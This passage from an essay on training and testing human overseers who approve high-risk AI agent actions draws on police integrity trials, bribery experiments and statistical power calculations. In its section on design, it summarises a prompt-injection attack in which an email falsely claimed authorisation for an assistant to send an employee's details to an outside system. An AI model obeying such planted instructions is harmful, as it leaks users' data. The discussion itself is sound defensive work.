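| Average number of tails | 2.00 | 2.55 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

The effect of being in a treated district is estimated by comparing all officers in the treated districts with all officers in the untreated ones, whether or not they attended the training. The comparison is fair because the districts were chosen for training at random. But it understates the training's effect on the officers who attended, because it averages their results with those of colleagues who stayed on duty.

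The researchers had to undo this averaging to estimate the effect of attending. Attendance was about 47 percentage points higher in the treated districts than in the control districts, where six officers had also attended. If the training affected only people who went, this extra attendance produced the whole fall of 10.9 points, so the effect on each person who attended was 10.9 divided by 0.47, or about 23 points. In their text, Harris and colleagues give the effect of being in a treated district on reports of exactly three tails as about 18 points, but their table shows 8. The 18-point figure is the effect of attending before adjustment for officers' characteristics.

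The larger figure is more relevant to an employer who can make everyone attend, and the smaller to one who expects half the staff to miss the session. Both are uncertain. By a rough calculation, the true effect of attending on reports of more than two tails could be anything from a fall of 49 points to a rise of 3.

The average number of tails reported, the most natural measure of how much the officers gained by lying, hardly changed. "Exactly three tails" is an odd measure of honesty, because an officer who switched from falsely reporting three tails to falsely reporting four would count as an improvement. The researchers had planned a dice game until the pandemic made it impractical, so their registered plan could not have specified these measures.

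Other comparisons make it more likely that the training had some effect. Officers who attended were 17 percentage points less likely than control officers to report more than two tails, while colleagues who had not attended behaved almost exactly like the control group. Attendees were slightly younger and lower in rank, which could explain part of the gap. But before the training, all the groups had cheated about equally in another game, in which each officer thought of a number, rolled a die and earned money by claiming a match. About 61% claimed a match, although honest players would match only one time in six.

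### From coin tosses to bribes

An officer who lied about a coin toss could not be caught, so *pL* was zero. In the model's terms, the game shows whether an officer's moral cost was higher than the value of a lie. But the most anyone could earn was 40 cedis, or about $7, so an officer who stopped lying may have a moral cost of $10 or $100,000. The engineer in the example needs a moral cost above $47,000 to refuse the larger bribe, and a game with such small prizes can't show whether training would produce one that high.

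Cheating in a game also differs from taking a bribe because nobody asks the player to cheat. A driver who offers an officer money does so face to face, may plead or threaten, and may know the officer's superior. An officer who accepts also breaks a duty to the public, whereas a false report about a coin costs a research project a few dollars. Some people who cheat in the game might be ashamed to take a bribe, and some honest players might find it hard to refuse a friend.

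Harris and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated in such games also behaved worse elsewhere. For example, cheating predicted absence from work among health workers in India and fare dodging in France. These studies are a good reason to take the result seriously, but they show only that dishonest people tend to be dishonest in more than one setting. A course that improves behaviour in one setting may not improve it in another. Trainees could come to dislike lying to researchers more without changing their attitude to taking money from drivers. An employer could learn more by having someone offer staff a fake bribe, though such integrity tests also have problems.

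### Three months of extra court cases

The researchers had planned to measure bribery on the road by surveying minibus drivers and sending observers on their routes, but the pandemic prevented this, so they used police records instead. They reasoned that an officer who takes a bribe usually lets the driver go, so more court cases could mean fewer bribes.

Only 17 of the 32 districts had usable records, because the police had combined the figures for many of the others. The table shows the change in treated districts relative to control districts, per officer per month.

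| Per officer per month | Control districts before the training | Change in months 1–3 | Change in months 4–6 | Change after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 0.19 | +0.26 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Cases sent to court | 0.14 | +0.24 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Convictions | 0.12 | +0.24 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Fines (cedis) | 65 | +126 | +123 | −16 |

In the first three months after the training, the rate of cases more than doubled from a low base of about one case per officer every five months. In a district with 17 officers, the increase would be about four extra cases a month. Fines stayed higher for six months, but the other gains had mostly faded by then. Over the whole period after the training, none of the four measures rose significantly.

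Only four of the 17 districts were controls, so unusual events in one of them could have changed the result. More cases could also mean that officers worked harder without taking fewer bribes. A previously idle officer might begin to stop speeding drivers, take some to court and accept money from the rest.

Harris and colleagues suggest that the gains faded because the officers needed reminders. The WhatsApp groups were most active in the first three months, and cases rose again briefly after the award ceremony. They also consider whether drivers everywhere began to obey the law, but think this less likely because the police still brought so few cases. Colleagues and superiors may also have pressured officers who tried to change.

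The promotion figures give some support to this last explanation. By the second survey, about two years after the first, all the lower-ranked officers in the control districts had been promoted. Lower-ranked officers in the treated districts were about 12 percentage points less likely to have been promoted, which works out to roughly 11 people. Nobody recorded why they missed out, so the figures don't show that superiors punished honesty. Still, the gap is a reason to watch the careers of people who refuse improper requests.

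### Whom the training reached

A briber needs to find only one overseer with few qualms about taking a bribe, so it matters whether training reaches the people who are most likely to accept. In Ghana, the researchers concluded that the training worked mainly on officers who had joined the police to serve the community, about 60% of the total. Their answers to questions about values improved, while other officers' answers did not change.

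This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the differences between the two kinds of officer in values and in cheating in the game were small enough to be due to chance. The officers who had joined for other reasons improved more in their attitudes towards citizens. Lower-ranked officers also seemed to benefit more than senior ones, but that difference could be due to chance too.

If the researchers are right, this kind of course may work poorly for AI reviewers. Police officers join an organisation with a uniform and a public purpose, and many can remember why they wanted to belong to it. Contractors who review flagged outputs may have taken the job because it was available. A trainer could explain whom their decisions protect, such as job applicants whom a hiring tool would otherwise reject unfairly. But this would give them a new reason to care about the work instead of reviving an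 old one, and the Ghana trial provides little evidence that two days are enough for that.

The course also seems to have reduced cheating more among women than among men, although Harris and colleagues mention this only briefly. U4, a Norwegian centre for research on corruption, reviewed studies of integrity training and criticised them for paying too little attention to gender. An employer with a few dozen overseers could not settle whether training affects men and women differently, because its groups would be too small.

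### Law students who thought their peers were honest

Trainees' beliefs about their colleagues may matter more than the lessons. In *Right in the Middle*, Borcan, Grabher-Meyer and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned law students in Ukraine to an interactive integrity course or to no course. All the students then played a game as go-betweens who could help a firm bribe a public official. The course changed students' attitudes to corruption, but it significantly reduced corrupt behaviour only when they knew they were playing alongside others who had taken it.

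One of the researchers later described the result differently. In *Anti-corruption and compliance policies*, Grabher-Meyer (2025) reports that students randomly chosen to learn that most of their peers had completed the course behaved more ethically, whether or not they had taken it themselves. They overestimated how honest the course had made the others and tried to match that level of honesty.

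The earlier account implies that an employer should train its overseers and make sure they know their colleagues have been trained too. In the later account, telling overseers about their colleagues' training is the effective part, and the training matters mainly because it makes that message true. The later account probably deserves more weight, since it comes from someone who worked on both.

In either case, the employer would be relying on a belief that events can disprove. If an overseer thinks none of her colleagues would take a bribe, and two are then arrested for it, she may decide that she was the only one refusing. The employer shouldn't exaggerate what the course has achieved. It could say, if its records show this, that everyone has completed the training and that most people who receive offers report them.

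The Ghana trial gives mixed support to the idea that colleagues matter. The course helped attendees about equally, regardless of how many colleagues from their district also attended. Officers who did not attend tended to report fewer tails when more of their colleagues had attended, but this could be chance after correcting for the number of tests. Local numbers may have made little difference to attendees because the trainer had presented "Agents of Change" as a national group.

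There is little other good evidence on ethics training. Harris and colleagues note that a study of an ethics programme for 108 public employees in Israel had no control group. The closest comparisons they cite are studies of motivation in general. Training that emphasised the purpose of the job improved the work of community health workers in Pakistan, while short videos about the importance of the work had no effect on health workers in Guinea-Bissau. This fits the idea that a video is not enough to change people's motives, but neither study tested whether anyone would refuse a bribe.

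Anti-corruption policy usually combines such training with other measures. U4 describes codes of conduct and integrity training as complements to laws that let authorities investigate and punish corruption. An employer that trained its overseers but never checked their approvals would rely entirely on *m*.

### Refusing a bribe without reporting it

The Ghana course had no robust effect on whether officers reported misconduct. Officers in the treated districts scored slightly higher on questions about reporting, but a larger share of them had also reported something before the training (36.5%, compared with 21.3% in the control districts). Once the researchers adjusted for earlier differences, the gap could easily have been due to chance.

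Before the training, officers averaged about 4.4 out of 5 when asked whether they knew where to report corruption, but only 3.2 when asked whether they felt comfortable reporting it. Lack of knowledge was probably not what kept them from reporting, so a lesson on how to fill in the form would have added little. They may have needed evidence that a report would not damage their careers.

The earlier example of 20 engineers, any of whom can approve a request alone, shows how much reporting matters. Suppose a briber approaches them one after another, and 10% would accept his money. If those who refuse say nothing, he has the same 88% chance of success as the attacker who lied to them. If half of those who refuse report him, and the company blocks his request after the first report, his chance falls to about 18%. If everyone who refuses reports him, his chance is 10%, because he succeeds only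 if the first engineer accepts. Training that made engineers slightly more honest without making them report would reduce his chance much less.

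## A training programme for AI overseers and how to test it

Suppose a company has 50 people who approve high-risk actions by AI agents, such as payments, new permissions and changes to live systems. A training programme for them has to rely on findings about nurses, office workers and police officers, and on a good deal of judgement. It should teach a few procedures and have the team rehearse them, because general warnings have done little to change behaviour at work. The company also has to make the procedures practical and check whether people follow them.

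### What the team would learn

The programme would start with a short list of requests that nobody may approve on one person's word, whoever is asking. For this team, the list might cover giving an agent new payment permissions, letting it export customer data, switching off its monitoring, restarting it after a safety stop and adding someone to the list of approvers. The company would choose the items by how much damage each approval could do and whether anyone could undo it. If the list covered half of the day's requests, overseers would soon look for ways around it.

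Every request on the list would need a call-back and two approvals. The table shows what the team would practise and how well evidence supports each part.

| Skill | Rehearsal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the list | Sorting 20 sample requests against the clock | Evidence that narrow training works better than broad training; the choice of items is judgement |
| Call-back | Taking a call from a trainer who plays an impatient colleague | Judgement, illustrated by the Arup fraud |
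| Reporting an approach or a threat | Phoning the security team, which responds as it would to a real report | Judgement; evidence that practice under stress improves performance |
| Refusing a superior | Turning down a real manager | Mixed evidence from hospitals |
| Resisting an agent's arguments | Reading a short warning before a shift, then checking the claims in a misleading request | Evidence from online volunteers, mostly tested straight away |

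An overseer needs one phone number, answered at any hour, for reporting an approach. She would practise saying who contacted her, what they wanted and whether anyone is in danger. She would also learn exactly what the company promises not to punish, and that she should report even things that may be innocent, such as an offer of a consulting fee. The threat drill would include the duress signal and would continue until the security team had cancelled the approval.

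Refusing a superior is easier with a prepared sentence, such as "I can't approve this on a call, so I've sent it for a second approval." Managers should join the drills and practise accepting that answer.

The team could train in five groups of ten, since small classes seem to improve performance under stress more than large ones. A half-day session followed by a 15-minute drill each month would take about seven hours per person in the first year. The monthly interval is a guess that assumes practised skills last longer than the benefit of the Dutch leaflet.

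### How to make a call-back

An overseer who receives a listed request ends the conversation, looks up the requester's number in the company directory and calls it. She asks "What have you asked me to approve?" rather than "Did you ask for the payment change?", because a busy head of department might say yes to the second question while thinking of a different change. She then records who answered and what they said.

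Under pressure, people may try to verify a suspicious email by replying to it, calling the number in its signature or joining a video meeting that the requester has set up, as the Arup employee did. Drills should therefore include a false number that is easier to find than the real one. The company must also prevent the AI agents from editing the directory.

When the request comes from an agent, the overseer should phone the person responsible for the agent's task, because asking the agent to confirm only gets her the same account again. If nobody answers, the request waits or goes to a named deputy. Without deputies, staff will learn to skip the check at times when the responsible person is hard to reach, such as Friday evenings.

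A call-back shows only that the right person made the request. It does not help if that person has taken a bribe or is acting under threat, so the company also needs another approver.

### Two approvers and one convincing story

If each of two approvers wrongly accepts 10% of false requests and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false request 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the same stories deceive both of them, the figure is 10% and the extra approver adds nothing. In between, the pair's failure rate is

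*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each person's failure rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both people always fail on the same requests. With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the pair fails 5.5% of the time.

The difference matters more when an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who tried 25 separate pairs would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once if errors within each pair were independent, but about a 76% chance if *r* were 0.5.

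The approvers are less likely to make the same mistake if the company gives them different checks. One could make the call-back while the other compares the request with the invoice or contract behind it. Neither should see the other's decision before recording their own, because a person who sees that a colleague has approved the request may stop checking.

Two-person approval may also work poorly against bribery. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 people in Munich played a game in which a briber could pay an official for a favour that harmed others. Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. If a pair disagreed, they could choose again and then chat for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect.

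Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% with two, even though this veto should have made them rarer. When the two officials had to split the bribe, the rate was still 42%. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned the favour could hope for more bribes later. Schikora concludes from the players' choices and messages that pairs were better at pursuing this profit, which crowded out concern for others.

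Schikora's experiment is a good reason to stop approvers from working with the same partner every day or negotiating over a request before they decide. It does not show that an AI company should go back to single approvals, because the instructions never mentioned bribery, no player could report another and nobody risked losing a job. Results also vary with the design. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people on the briber's side to agree, which had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

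### Rotation and limits on authority

Changing who handles a request makes it harder for a briber to build a relationship with an overseer. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested this in another bribery game, which lasted 30 rounds. Officials made the decision that favoured the briber and harmed others 43.3% of the time when each briber faced the same official throughout, and 14.3% of the time when the computer matched players at random each round. The average bribe was also 44% lower with random matching.

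One weakness of the comparison is that the results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, not from a random split of the same participants. But later experiments support the same conclusion. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes but made officials less likely to accept them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers.

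Rotation usually costs money because people have to learn new jobs, and Abbink's game left this cost out. The team of 50 could avoid most of it, since its members already do the same work. Software could draw two approvers at random for each listed request. If a briber had paid five of the 50, the chance that both approvers were among those five would be 10 in 1,225, or 0.8%. The company would need to stop the briber from withdrawing and resubmitting a request until two people he had paid were drawn.

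Limits on overseers' authority reduce what a briber gains if he succeeds. For example, no pair of overseers could let an AI agent pay out more than $10,000 a day, and permissions could expire after a month. Raising the limit would require approval from someone outside the team. These limits work equally well against deception and threats.

### Can better design replace training?

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that companies should limit the harm that successful manipulation can do. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a web page, email or other content so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. In one attack that outside researchers reported, an email about a company restructuring claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

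OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such an email because spotting it is as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. The company compares an AI agent to a human customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker or threaten him, so the employer caps refunds and uses software to flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving the agent the same controls a human would need in its position.

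OpenAI had earlier written that prompt injection, like scams on people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called that comparison misleading. The case for limiting overseers' authority requires only that some people will sometimes give in, however closely people resemble AI models, and the experiments on keys, phone calls and phishing amply support that premise. OpenAI's claim that such limits work well for people is less secure, because OpenAI gives no data.

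In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, security executive Lenny Zeltser makes a related case against relying on awareness training. He argues that people come to trust a tool that helps them every day, and that nobody can stay suspicious of it all day. Telling staff to be careful with AI therefore repeats the mistake of telling them to be suspicious of links they need for their work. When the tool misleads someone, the log usually records only that the person took the action, so investigators may blame that person alone.

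Zeltser presents an argument but no trial, and the title overstates it, because short warnings reduced an AI's influence on volunteers, at least for the length of a conversation. The argument still fits overseers well, because they may use the same agent for months. Zeltser recommends confirmation steps that the agent can't bypass, logs of what the agent suggested, and exercises that include misleading AI advice. Zeltser also wants staff to learn when to contact security, which is a form of training.

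Design can't replace training entirely, because people still have to carry out many of the procedures. Software can refuse a payment above $10,000, but it can't easily tell whether an overseer phoned the right person or just ticked the box. OpenAI's safeguard has the same limit. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the system sometimes blocks the transfer and sometimes asks the user to confirm it, in which case an attacker needs to persuade only the user.

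Following a procedure also takes practice because it can be socially awkward. An overseer who knows the call-back rule may still break it when her manager sounds hurt that she doesn't trust him. The company should therefore automate the steps it can and spend its training time on those that still depend on a person.

### Why 50 people are too few

To test the programme, the company could train a random half of the team, send everyone the same false requests and compare the failure rates. Suppose the true rate is 10% without training and 5% with it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

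*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when training has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

The company has 25. Even if the programme prevented every failure, a standard exact test would find a statistically significant effect only if at least six of the 25 untrained people failed. If each untrained person had a 10% chance of failing, that would happen about 3% of the time. A disappointing result from one round of tests would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the training works.

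#### Repeated tests and pooled results

Testing each person repeatedly helps, but less than testing more people would, because some people are consistently more careful than others. If the correlation between a person's results is 0.1, 12 tests per person give about as much information as 5.7 tests on different people. A year of monthly tests would then give each group the equivalent of about 143 people, each tested once. Even with unlimited tests, that figure could not exceed 250.

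The company could measure the effect of training better by testing everyone for six months, training a randomly chosen half, and then testing everyone for another six months. Comparing each person's results with her own earlier ones removes much of the effect of lasting differences between people. But overseers may also learn to recognise the company's fake approaches, so both halves should receive the same new scenarios in each period.

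Several companies could also pool their results. If each had 50 overseers and trained a random half, about 18 companies would be enough with one test per person. The companies would have to use the same test requests and agree on what counts as a failure. Trained overseers may teach their untrained colleagues, which would hide part of the effect, so the companies might prefer to train some whole teams and leave others untrained. But teammates tend to behave alike, and even a correlation of 0.02 between them would roughly double the number of companies needed, to about 35. Few companies will want rivals to see how often their staff approve false requests, so an independent body might have to hold the data.

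A single company can learn more by measuring behaviour that training changes a lot. Suppose that untrained overseers make a proper call-back on 40% of listed requests and trained overseers on 80%. By the same formula, about 20 people per group would be enough to detect this difference, though the formula is rough for such small groups. The company can check phone records for genuine requests as well as false ones. A low call-back rate after training shows at once that the training has not worked, though a higher rate does not prove that real attacks will fail.

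### False bribes

In an integrity test, a police force secretly stages a chance for an officer to misbehave and watches what the officer does. For example, an undercover officer may hand in a wallet full of cash or offer a bribe. Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing* distinguishes random tests, which are meant to deter misconduct, from targeted tests of people already under suspicion.

Random tests have often found little. U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption* describes a 1996 review of the New York police by the consultants KPMG. In a sample of 355 random tests of 762 officers, nobody committed a crime and seven broke procedure. Officers committed crimes in 12 of 45 targeted tests. Targeted officers were already more likely to be corrupt, but they also faced more elaborate scenarios, and officers in the random tests may have realised they were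 being tested. According to the Parliament of Australia, KPMG concluded that the random tests did not justify their cost.

The company would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it offered all 50 overseers a bribe and nobody accepted, the true share who would accept such an offer could still be as high as 6%, or three people. By the bribe inequality, overseers who refused $500 might also still accept $50,000.

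Raising the offer would make the test more informative but less fair. A United Nations handbook that the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Cavca v. Moldova* (2025) warns against extreme temptation, because a test should not make offenders of people who would otherwise have stayed honest. A fair test therefore can't include the large offers that matter most for high-risk approvals.

The Cavca case also shows how a test can go wrong. Verfassungsblog's *It's Not a Trap* (2025) explains that a tester posed as a homeowner who had illegally cut down a tree and offered an environmental official a bribe. The official refused while other people were present. When the tester tried again in private, the official asked him to leave the chainsaw in his car, and the official later lost his job.

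The court held that such a test is not in itself entrapment, even without prior suspicion of the individual, but that it requires strong procedural guarantees. It ruled for the official because the Moldovan courts had not properly examined his claim that the tester had entrapped him, but it did not decide whether the claim was true. The ruling concerns public officials, so a private company would need its own legal advice, but the safeguards are sensible for any employer. They include telling staff in advance that tests may happen, having someone independent approve the plan, and letting anyone who fails challenge the result.

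Unannounced fake threats are harder to justify. An overseer who receives a fake threat against her son feels real fear, however honest she is, and may call the police or rush to his school before anyone can explain. The company should rehearse threats only with volunteers who know it is an exercise, and measure how quickly they contact the security team and how quickly the team acts.

### Trust and reporting

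Testing can increase reporting. In 2014, Moldovan officials reported 18 bribe offers and other improper approaches in the seven and a half months before integrity testing began (about two a month), and 158 in the four and a half months after (about 35 a month). Officials may have reported more partly to protect themselves, because they suspected that an offer could be a test. Tilman Hoppe, a supporter of the tests, writes in Verfassungsblog that reports fell back to almost zero after Moldova's constitutional court set back the reform.

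Training may explain some of the rise, since U4 also mentions 472 sessions on how to respond to bribe offers, and some of the reports may have concerned offers from the testers themselves. Still, this is the most encouraging result for overseers, because a single report can protect the whole team.

Tests can also do harm. According to U4, some New York officers became afraid to handle valuables, and the Australian Federal Police found that random testing could damage morale and productivity. Some Hungarian traffic police reportedly began demanding bribes from foreign drivers more often, because they were less likely to be undercover officers. An anxious AI overseer might delay sound requests, and a corrupt one might take bribes only from people he already knew.

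Disciplining overseers who fail a test would probably discourage their colleagues from reporting real mistakes. Zeltser recommends measuring whether employees reported an AI tool's odd behaviour rather than whether they fell for it. The company could thank everyone who reports, discuss each test with the whole team and keep individual results away from managers who decide on pay. It should also treat every report as real until it has checked. An overseer who has been told several times that a suspected attack was only a test may assume the same about a real one.

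I would be cautious about testing this team with random fake bribes, because they would reveal little about 50 people and could destroy much of the trust that reporting depends on.
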